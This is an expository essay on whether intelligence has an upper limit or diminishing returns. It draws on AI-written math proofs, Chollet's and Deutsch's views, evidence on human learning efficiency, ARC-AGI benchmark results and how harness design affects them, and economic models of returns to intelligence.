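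According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one paper claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is much stronger: it states that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that none of the released results solves a Millennium Prize Problem.

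The quality of the evidence varies. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, but four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without a formal check may contain errors. Some proofs may be hard for people to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

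Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch's set had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release.

### New ideas or new combinations?

These theorems are new knowledge in the sense that nobody knew whether they were true before. It is harder to say whether the ideas in the proofs are new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Experts can take a long time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

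Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548, which mathematicians had worked on since 1962. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short. It counts certain orderings of a graph's points in two ways and shows that the totals can agree only if the required tree is present. By contrast, Bloom thinks mathematicians will need some time to understand how the proof of problem 571 relates to earlier work.

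Astra probably did not recall these solutions from an obscure source. Three of its four proofs of problem 126 appear to be distinct arguments, each giving a different numerical bound. A model that had memorised one proof would be more likely to repeat it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October papers, on problems he thought could hardly be less related. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". The trick came from human mathematicians, but they had not seen that it could solve those problems.

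The origin of an idea can also be disputed. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Information Age, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

Even if every proof only combined old techniques, the results would still be evidence against a limit at the level of existing culture. Mathematicians had all the necessary techniques, in some cases for decades, but had not combined them. The literature therefore supported more conclusions than people had drawn from it, and a system could draw more of them without new evidence about the world.

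### What only a measurement can settle

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of progress because theorems follow from axioms. A model that proves a theorem has worked out what the axioms already implied, much as AlphaZero worked out good chess from the rules.

But reasoning alone often cannot settle questions about the world, because several theories may fit the evidence equally well, as with the falling apple. Before 2012, for example, theory allowed a range of masses for the Higgs boson, and physicists needed a collider to find the correct one.

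Many discoveries need both deduction and measurement. Suppose one medical journal reports that a drug makes blood flow more easily, and another reports that people with a certain disease have unusually thick blood. A model that reads both could suggest treating the disease with the drug, even if no doctor had thought of it. But the model could not tell from the articles whether the drug would help those patients or what side effects it might have, so someone would have to run a trial.

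Simulations do not remove this need. An engineer who trusts the equations of airflow can test thousands of wing designs on a computer, and a model could learn from the results. But the computer only works out what the equations imply, so if they leave out something important about real air, every simulated test will too.

A more intelligent system might need fewer measurements. If one of 1,000 candidate drugs works and a chemist tests them in random order, she will need about 500 tests on average. With a model that reliably ranked the right drug in its top ten, she would need at most ten.

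## Are humans already close to the limit?

How many tests a more intelligent system could save depends on how well people already use their evidence. According to the blogger Alex Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet believes they use it almost as well as anything could. In a 2026 post that Towell quotes, Chollet complains that people imagine intelligence as something like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He describes intelligence instead as a conversion ratio with an optimum, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements eventually become marginal.

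On this view, speed, working memory and perfect recall are separate from intelligence. Machines will have an advantage in all three, but Chollet says people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools.

The claim that humans are close to the limit builds on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Efficiency can have a maximum, which Towell identifies with Solomonoff induction, but that doesn't establish how close people are to it. Suppose a person needs 100 examples to learn some skill. If the best possible learner would need 90, people are close to the limit, and no machine could save more than a tenth of the examples. If it would need only 5, a machine could learn the skill from a twentieth of the evidence. Nobody has such a figure for human learning in general.

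### What a notebook adds to a mind

Towell agrees that people learn a lot from few examples, but only on the kinds of problems evolution prepared them for. Early humans had to keep track of a few companions, landmarks or steps in making a tool, so human minds suit problems that break into a few parts. He claims that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees weaknesses elsewhere. But as Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Chollet, one learner can still be more general than another in an orderly world. Human minds may well have blind spots, but we would need evidence about people to find them.

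Towell's better objection is that tools don't let people think about more variables at once. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still think about only around seven at a time. They would therefore miss a pattern that involves all 500 but doesn't show up in any group of seven. Towell thinks hunches are a sign of this bottleneck. An experienced mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why, perhaps because the unconscious part of the brain has found a pattern too complicated for conscious thought. If so, the brain can relate many variables at once, and the bottleneck affects only deliberate reasoning.

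A person with a notebook can also do more than Towell allows. For example, a lamp might have 500 switches, about half of which affect it, and light when an odd number of those are up. If someone sets the switches at random, the positions of any seven reveal nothing about whether the lamp is lit. But a person who writes down a little over 500 settings, and whether the lamp lit for each, can treat each as an equation and use school algebra to find which switches affect the lamp, looking at only a few digits at a time. This takes tens of millions of steps, which is roughly a year of work at one step per second without a break, or a fraction of a second on a computer.

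So a person with a notebook, a method and a lot of patience could find the pattern. But somebody had to invent the method, and a year per problem is too slow for most purposes. If the lamp also flickered at random now and then, no known method would find the pattern quickly, even on a computer.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and its shape depends on how they all interact. Towell argues that nobody could split this problem into pieces small enough for a human mind, and that AlphaFold succeeded by processing all the interactions at once.

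AlphaFold's design suggests otherwise. John Jumper and colleagues explained in *Nature* in 2021 that the network keeps a record for each pair of residues and repeatedly updates it by considering residues in groups of three, or triangles. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A protein with 300 residues has 90,000 records, counting each pair in both directions. Comparing each with every third residue gives 27 million triangles per update, and the network makes dozens of updates. Each comparison involves only three residues, but no person could work through them all. Other steps combine information from many residues, and nobody can easily put the numbers the network learned into words, so Towell is right that people cannot follow its reasoning in full.

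AlphaFold also had knowledge that no single person could absorb. It learned from a database of well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades. It also compared related proteins, using the fact, already known to biologists, that residues that touch tend to change together. Its success therefore shows what speed, memory and data can achieve, and Chollet had already set those aside. His claim about the ratio may still be right, but it is little reassurance, because a machine with a worse ratio than ours could still solve problems that we cannot.

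### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, the founder of quantum computing, thinks that no mind could differ fundamentally from ours except in speed and memory. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, which means that with enough time and storage it can run any program that any other computer can. Technology can add speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

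The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if understanding such an idea required a special piece of brain, that piece could only be another computer exchanging signals with the rest, so an artificial part that sent the same signals would work just as well. He guesses that someone could give an ape a human mind by changing its brain neuron by neuron. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he says that people are unique in their ability to create new explanations through conjecture and criticism, and that an artificial general intelligence would have the same ability. He calls such beings universal explainers.

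Patel objects that people already differ a great deal. In an American literacy survey, 21–24% of adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes this to culture and motivation, which he counts as software. He compares these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel also notes that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unknown trait the twins share may lead both sets of parents to treat them alike. Patel finds this hard to believe because parents in different families would all have to respond to a trait that no researcher has identified.

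But even if Deutsch is right about the twins, some programs learn faster than others. A laptop can run either the stubborn forecaster's method or the learner's from the coin example. It is equally universal either way, but only the learner's method makes good use of the evidence. Universality concerns what a mind could eventually compute, not how much evidence it needs, which is the question here.

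A related criticism, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that human brains don't meet the requirements for a universal computer, which needs unlimited memory and must accept any program. Human memory is finite, and nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. If an idea is too large for any human brain to hold, it is for practical purposes beyond human understanding, so a difference in memory capacity can become a difference in kind.

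Deutsch would add more hardware, but it is then unclear whose intelligence has grown. A language model with a trillion parameters performs about two trillion calculations for each token. A person doing them on paper at one per second would need more than 60,000 years to produce the first token, and could do so without understanding what it meant. A computer attached to the brain could finish much sooner, but the person might understand no more than before. Hernández-Orallo and Vold place AI tools on a continuum, from separate systems that people use loosely to processes that are part of their own thinking. What people can get done with a loosely used tool is not evidence of what they can understand, unless the tool is much closer to being part of their thinking.

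### How well evolution could do

Other researchers see no reason to think humans are near the top. Hutter, as mentioned earlier, doubts that they are. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Walsh recalls that Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin showed how closely people are related to apes, and he expects people to learn a similar lesson from AI. His paper mainly argues against the idea of runaway AI. His comparison is a reason not to assume that humans are special, but it does not show how far they are from any limit.

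Yudkowsky argues that evolution has had little time and many constraints. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, or around 200 generations. If intelligence rose gradually, people would have started building a civilisation soon after they became able to, so we should expect them to be only a little above the minimum intelligence needed. Evolution also had to produce a brain that could pass through the birth canal and run on the food available, and it could only make changes that improved on the previous design, whereas an engineer can start again.

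This argument is stronger for the intelligence needed to build a civilisation than for the efficiency that Chollet has in mind. Animals have been learning from experience for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had far longer to improve the basic method. Evolution sometimes comes close to a physical limit. For example, a rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Human learning may be similarly refined, with language and culture as recent additions, but nobody has shown that it is.

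Brains made of neurons may also have little room to improve. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 *Scientific American* article, the journalist Douglas Fox describes several ways evolution could make a brain more powerful, each of which has a drawback.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| A larger brain | More energy, and signals have further to travel |
| More connections between neurons | The wiring takes up more space |
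| Faster signals | Fibres must be thicker, so they use more space and energy |
| Smaller neurons | Signals become less reliable |

The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but already uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's thickness quadruples its cross-section, so a brain that sped up all its fibres this way would need four times as much room for them. Shrinking the fibres has a limit too. A neuron sends a signal by opening tiny channels in its membrane, and these sometimes open at random. In a very thin fibre, one stray opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to the size at which these false signals would overwhelm the real ones.

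These are limits on one material, like the limits on silicon chips in Ord's list. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while signals in an optical cable travel about two million times faster. The limits Fox describes also concern how many neurons a brain can have and how quickly they communicate. The same neurons might learn more from the same experience if they were connected differently or followed a different learning rule.

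### Two hundred million words

The usual evidence that humans learn efficiently is how little text they need. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 20 trillion would be 100,000 times the person's total.

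Kim and colleagues trained their models on the same amount of text, and even their best method would have levelled off at a loss of about 3.17. Models with losses around 3 can write fluent sentences but soon become incoherent. A person who hears or reads the same number of words becomes a competent adult, but also has other experience to learn from.

Humans also need less data than AI systems to learn other skills, such as driving. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience, that is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

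Some people object that hundreds of millions of years of evolution were equivalent to training a model. According to the essay, the results of that training would not fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times as much space. The genome must therefore specify something more like a method of learning than a finished set of parameters.

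However, a small amount of inherited information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as knowing about primes did for the mathematician. Evolution may have given humans many such concepts, which again raises the question of whether a prior counts as knowledge or intelligence.

A better reply in the essay is that models still learn slowly after pre-training. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, and a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less instruction. Evolution can't explain this difference if pre-training has already made up for the model's lack of evolutionary history.

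Counting what people take in through their senses narrows the gap in data between them and models. The essay estimates that everything people see, hear and feel by adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would then have had between 100 and 10,000 times as much data. The essay argues that this sensory data probably matters little, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see. Their example shows that people can do without one of these senses, but it doesn't show that they could learn as well from words alone.

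Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that even a model as large as a brain would still need far more text than humans, who learn from thousands of times less than current models. When developers divide their computation between size and data as the formula recommends, the extra loss due to limited size is about 0.82 times the extra loss due to limited data. A model of unlimited size would have no extra loss from limited size, so it could have 1.82 times as much from limited data and still reach the same total. Because the data term falls so slowly as text is added, such a model would need only about 8.5 times less text. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the reduction is about sevenfold.

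The formula describes one family of learning methods, and a new method might follow a different curve. People already seem to follow one, which makes them much more efficient than current training methods. But those methods may be very wasteful, so outperforming them does not mean that people are close to ideal.

### People compared with an ideal

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. People fall short of that by definition. Psychologists can measure how far short by using problems simple enough for them to calculate the ideal answer.

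In a classic experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on next. If one light comes on at random 70% of the time, the best strategy is to choose it every time and be right 70% of the time. Many people instead choose it about 70% of the time, which makes them right only about 58% of the time. They may be looking for a pattern, which is a sensible habit outside the laboratory, but an ideal learner would soon stop looking. Many people do improve with practice and feedback.

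People do better with familiar quantities. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. The typical answers were close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knew the real statistics. Michael Mozer and colleagues later showed that this could be an effect of averaging. If each person remembered only a few films, their individual guesses would be poor, but the typical guess of a large group could still look nearly ideal.

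These experiments suggest that how close people are to the limit depends on the problem. But the learner has only a few numbers to consider in each problem, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well people find new concepts, which is what Chollet most wants to measure.

### Learning the rules of a new game

Chollet's ARC tests measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In Hackett's example in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, the solver copies the pink squares and adds a yellow one to turn each L-shape into a two-by-two square.

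Towell cites the human score of about 85% on this test, and the lower scores of AI systems, as support for Chollet's view of human efficiency. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* explains that Chollet got the 85% by testing workers from an online marketplace, and that his interviewer doubted they were typical. AI systems also no longer score lower than people, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. Chollet regards the test as the simplest possible assessment of fluid intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that passing it shows only that a system has some.

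The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while Opus 5 scored 90.4%. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), wrote a program that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. Without a neural network, it solved 13% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each.

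ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small computer games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. On each level, the test divides that person's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, with a maximum score of 100%. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and an AI that takes 10 or fewer gets 100%. Later levels count for more.

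People solved all 135 games, but not everyone necessarily solved every game, and a typical person could score below 100%. Someone who took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player on every level would score 44%.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
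| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC Prize's official one | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official one | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official one | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 98.6% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are from July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold gain, so the two scores in the table probably come from tests that differed in other ways too. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not made them for this test and offers them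 to all its customers.

He does not accept harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflects the designers' intelligence, much as Deep Blue's chess did.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's September results. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next. At the same reasoning effort, using the Provider Adapter instead of the Standard harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and lowered the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332. At a slightly lower effort, Astra reached 99.9% for $18,817.

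Astra had a notebook in both cases, but it learned the games much better when it could also keep its train of thought. Notes were a poor substitute for memory, as Towell would expect. The result also challenges Chollet's separation of memory from intelligence, because the same model scores very differently on his own test depending on how it remembers.

Cost is another measure of efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, on the principle that intelligence means solving problems with few resources. With the Standard harness, Astra's cheapest results came at higher effort settings. At medium effort it scored 38.6% for $48,090, nearly twice the cost of its best run, because it made more moves and each move required another call to the model.

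Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. If efficiency means learning a new game from few actions, a machine is now more efficient than the typical person, so the typical person cannot be optimally efficient.

Astra and the humans it was compared with did not have the same knowledge or computation. The score counts only actions, so Astra could reason at length before each one without penalty. It may also have practised on thousands of similar games, far more than most adults have played. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than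 that predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. No such test of Astra was available, so the same explanation can't be ruled out for its score.

Chollet could also point out that Astra needed an enormous amount of training to become such an efficient player. His 2019 formula divides skill by experience, so all that training would lower Astra's score. The same machines look inefficient next to children because that comparison includes their training, which is far less efficient than a child's learning. The comparison here starts with the finished model, which can learn the rules of a new game faster than most adults, without changing its parameters.

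Neither comparison measures how far people are from the best possible learner. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but its scale stops at the second-best of ten players, so a system that did far better would still score 100%. Researchers could get a rough bound by counting the actions needed by someone who already knew the rules. Suppose the second-best player takes 10 actions on a level and the shortest solution takes 6. The best possible learner could then use at most 40% fewer actions than that player. Its advantage on that level could not be larger, even though it might be much better than people at harder problems.

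## Do further gains in intelligence buy less and less?

Claims about diminishing returns to intelligence often depend on how gains are measured. For example, a player who needs six actions per level instead of ten uses 40% fewer actions per level, but finishes 67% more levels with the same number of actions.

### The same progress on different scales

Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, so some papers describe their progress as only linear. But because Elo is logarithmic, a steady rise in it means an exponential rise in the odds of winning, which grow tenfold with every 400 points. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, gains 400 points every ten years and never draws:

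| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three measures describe the same games, but the Elo gains are constant, the gains in odds keep growing, and the gains in the chance of winning almost vanish after the first decade. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. The last decade of progress is worth almost nothing to someone betting on a single game, but it raises the program's chance of winning 1,000 games in a row from about 1 in 21,000 to 37%.

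A change of scale can even turn a finite maximum into infinity. Hutter imagines a scale on which a program that plays perfect chess has an intelligence of 1. If I is a program's intelligence on that scale, someone could instead report 1/(1 − I). The new number is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and infinite when the program plays perfectly. A program that improved steadily on the original scale would reach infinity on the new one in a finite time, although it had only mastered chess. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which adding 0.001 always makes a program slightly more intelligent, but he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

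Engineers use the same formula when they measure reliability by the average number of tasks between failures. A system that gets 90% of tasks right fails once in 10 tasks, and one that gets 99% right fails once in 100. At 100% it never fails, so the average is infinite. Ord compares this to the infinite values that an early description of black holes gave at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to show that these came from the choice of coordinates.

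He adds that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR collected. Such a system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

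Changing the scale used to rate chess players does not affect whether a best player exists. People can label perfect play 1, 100% or infinity without changing the order of the players. But the scale does determine whether the last improvements before perfection look large or small. An upper bound on intelligence could therefore be a fact about minds, while a claim of diminishing returns has no definite meaning until someone specifies what they are measuring.

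### Minds with no single order

There may not even be a definite order from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think of general intelligence as using information to reach many goals in many settings. To turn that into one number, a tester has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts. They argue that any such list is arbitrary, and that an equally plausible one could give a very different result.

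Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in recognising objects, while another scores 60 in both. The first system leads by 65 to 60 if the two tasks count equally, but trails by about 57 to 60 if recognising objects counts twice as much.

People have uneven abilities. They learn languages easily but cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be uneven in ways that seem strange to us, with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. If so, a system's high score on an IQ test would be weak evidence of what else it can do.

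Hutter's measure avoids an arbitrary list of tasks by covering every computable environment, but its weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which is also arbitrary. The objection is weaker for the narrow sense of intelligence used here, because log loss can rank any two systems that predict the same data, although the order may change with different data. And if one system is at least as good as another at every task, it can't score lower under any choice of weights. But the objection does rule out a single curve of returns, because the same improvement may be worth a great deal in one field and nothing in another.

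### What ten times the money buys

Measuring inputs and outputs in ordinary units such as money is one way around the problem of scale. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman makes claims about both. He says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly computation and data. If every tenfold increase in resources adds one point, a six-point gain takes a million times the resources.

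Altman also claims that the social and economic value of each added point of intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. On this view, each additional dollar may produce more value than the last even though it buys less intelligence.

If each point takes ten times the money, the value per dollar rises only when a point multiplies the value by more than ten. If a point only doubles the value, the value per dollar falls to a fifth. Growth that is faster than exponential must eventually pass the tenfold threshold, but it may take a while. Suppose the first four points multiply the value by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The value per dollar falls with each of the first three points and rises only with the fourth, so investors would have to pay for three disappointing steps first.

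Altman offers no data for the claim about value and no unit for intelligence. Without a unit, the logarithm is partly a matter of definition. Someone could define intelligence as ten to the power of Altman's number, which would make it proportional to resources. The relationship between resources and value, which is what matters to an investor, would stay the same.

His remaining observation is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He cites a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If the logarithm also applies to the cost of using a model, a customer who spends the same amount every year gains about a point a year. Each extra dollar could therefore buy less at any given moment while intelligence kept rising steadily.

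### A ceiling on the speed of discovery

Luuk measures the benefit of intelligence in time. His researcher chooses which hypothesis to test next from a pool, in which a share r would lead to progress. With probability b, the researcher identifies the best of these useful hypotheses. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from the whole pool. The chance of a useful pick is:

b + (1 − b)r

Here b represents intelligence. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a researcher with a b of 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time, and a researcher with a b of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. If all tests take equally long, the first researcher reaches the next useful result 4.8 times as fast on average.

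| Share of hypotheses that are useful | Useful picks, b = 0.9 | Useful picks, b = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 8.99 |

As useful hypotheses get rarer, the advantage over random picking approaches 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. It can never exceed that, however hard the problem is.

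Luuk also ran 3,000 simulations in which agents explored an artificial world with 100 hypotheses to confirm or reject. An agent could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and the value of a discovery depended on what else the agent had confirmed. Luuk varied how much the agents knew at the start, how many useless hypotheses were mixed in, and how long a test took. In some scenarios, agents also needed slow official approval to test ten hypotheses on which many others depended. The table gives the average time an agent took to make every gain available to it.

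| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much known, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Much known, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Little known, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Little known, fast tests, approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Little known, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
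| Little known, slow tests, approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Adding useless hypotheses made the weaker agent more than four times slower but hardly affected the stronger one. Luuk argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who expects superintelligence to transform science quickly. Greater intelligence gives a large advantage only where ordinary researchers waste most of their tests. In the physical sciences, each test also takes a long time, so even a researcher who wastes none may progress slowly.

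Approvals reduced the advantage because they slowed the stronger agent proportionally more. With fast tests, the stronger agent took about five times as long when approvals were added, and the weaker agent took 1.6 times as long. In every scenario, an agent that chose perfectly was at most 12% faster than one with a b of 0.9, because an agent that already chooses well spends nearly all its time on tests it cannot avoid.

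### How much of the ceiling is built in

The limit of 9 follows from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. Because b is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so no agent can reach its next useful result more than ten times sooner than an agent with a b of 0.1. This does not show how far apart two minds can be, because the limit is higher when the weaker agent has a lower b. In Luuk's own simulations with slow tests and no approvals, the agent with a b of 0.9 finished 82 times sooner than one that chose almost entirely at random.

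The formula also assumes that b stays the same as the problem gets harder, and the ceiling is independent of difficulty only if that is true. A researcher with a b of 0.1 would identify the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, whether one in ten hypotheses is useful or one in a million. Real researchers probably get worse at spotting good ideas as those ideas become rarer. If only one hypothesis in 10,000 is useful, a researcher with a b of 0.9 is 9,000 times faster than someone who can't tell good hypotheses from bad.

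The agents also never have to think of a hypothesis, because they start with all of them in the pool. But real researchers can miss an idea for a long time. Mathematicians worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture for more than 60 years without finding the short argument that proved it. The formula sets no limit on the advantage of a researcher who thinks of an idea over one who never would.

Another assumption is that each test only accepts or rejects one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative tests would reduce the number needed only by a constant factor, but the saving can grow with the size of the problem. Suppose one of a million blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one by one takes about 500,000 tests on average. A chemist could instead mix a little blood from half the samples and test the mixture, which tells her which half contains the virus. If she keeps halving the remaining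 samples, she needs only 20 tests, which is nearly as good as someone who could foresee the answer would do. Few experiments can be combined this neatly, and a drug trial, for example, can't give a patient half a million drugs at once.

Luuk acknowledges that his simulations leave out faster methods of testing, but he points out that developing and checking a new method also takes time. A new method can still shorten the project overall. If 100 tests take 100 days each, the project takes 10,000 days. If a team first spends 1,000 days developing a test that takes 10 days, the project takes 2,000 days.

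His claim that the total time has a minimum holds up better than his claim that the advantage has a ceiling. Even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. When a discovery depends on several tests that must be done in sequence, no agent, however intelligent, can make it faster than those tests allow, unless it finds a quicker test or a route that needs fewer tests.

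### When something else runs short

Economists call the extra output from adding a little more of one input its marginal return. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes thinking about intelligence this way in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has a pilot for every plane, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He suggests asking which other inputs would run short if intelligence became plentiful.

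Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the size of the effect. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. Thinking twice as fast cuts the total to eight years, ten times as fast to 6.4, and infinitely fast to six. The first doubling saves two years, and all further speedups together can save only two more.

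Even so, Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That would be a tenfold acceleration, far less than one might expect from the speed of computers alone. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will have less effect than people imagine because of diminishing marginal returns to intelligence.

This argument does not require a limit on intelligence itself. Even if minds could improve forever, further improvements would matter less and less while planes, laboratories or patients stayed scarce. If those became plentiful, the returns to intelligence would rise again.

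### The debate in 2026

In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith considers the stronger claim that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He asks why employment has hardly changed and productivity is growing at a decent but unremarkable rate when AI systems are now solving famous mathematical problems. One explanation he cites is that governance and other frictions are slowing the effects of AI. Another is Chollet's view that intelligence has an optimum and that smart people are not far from it.

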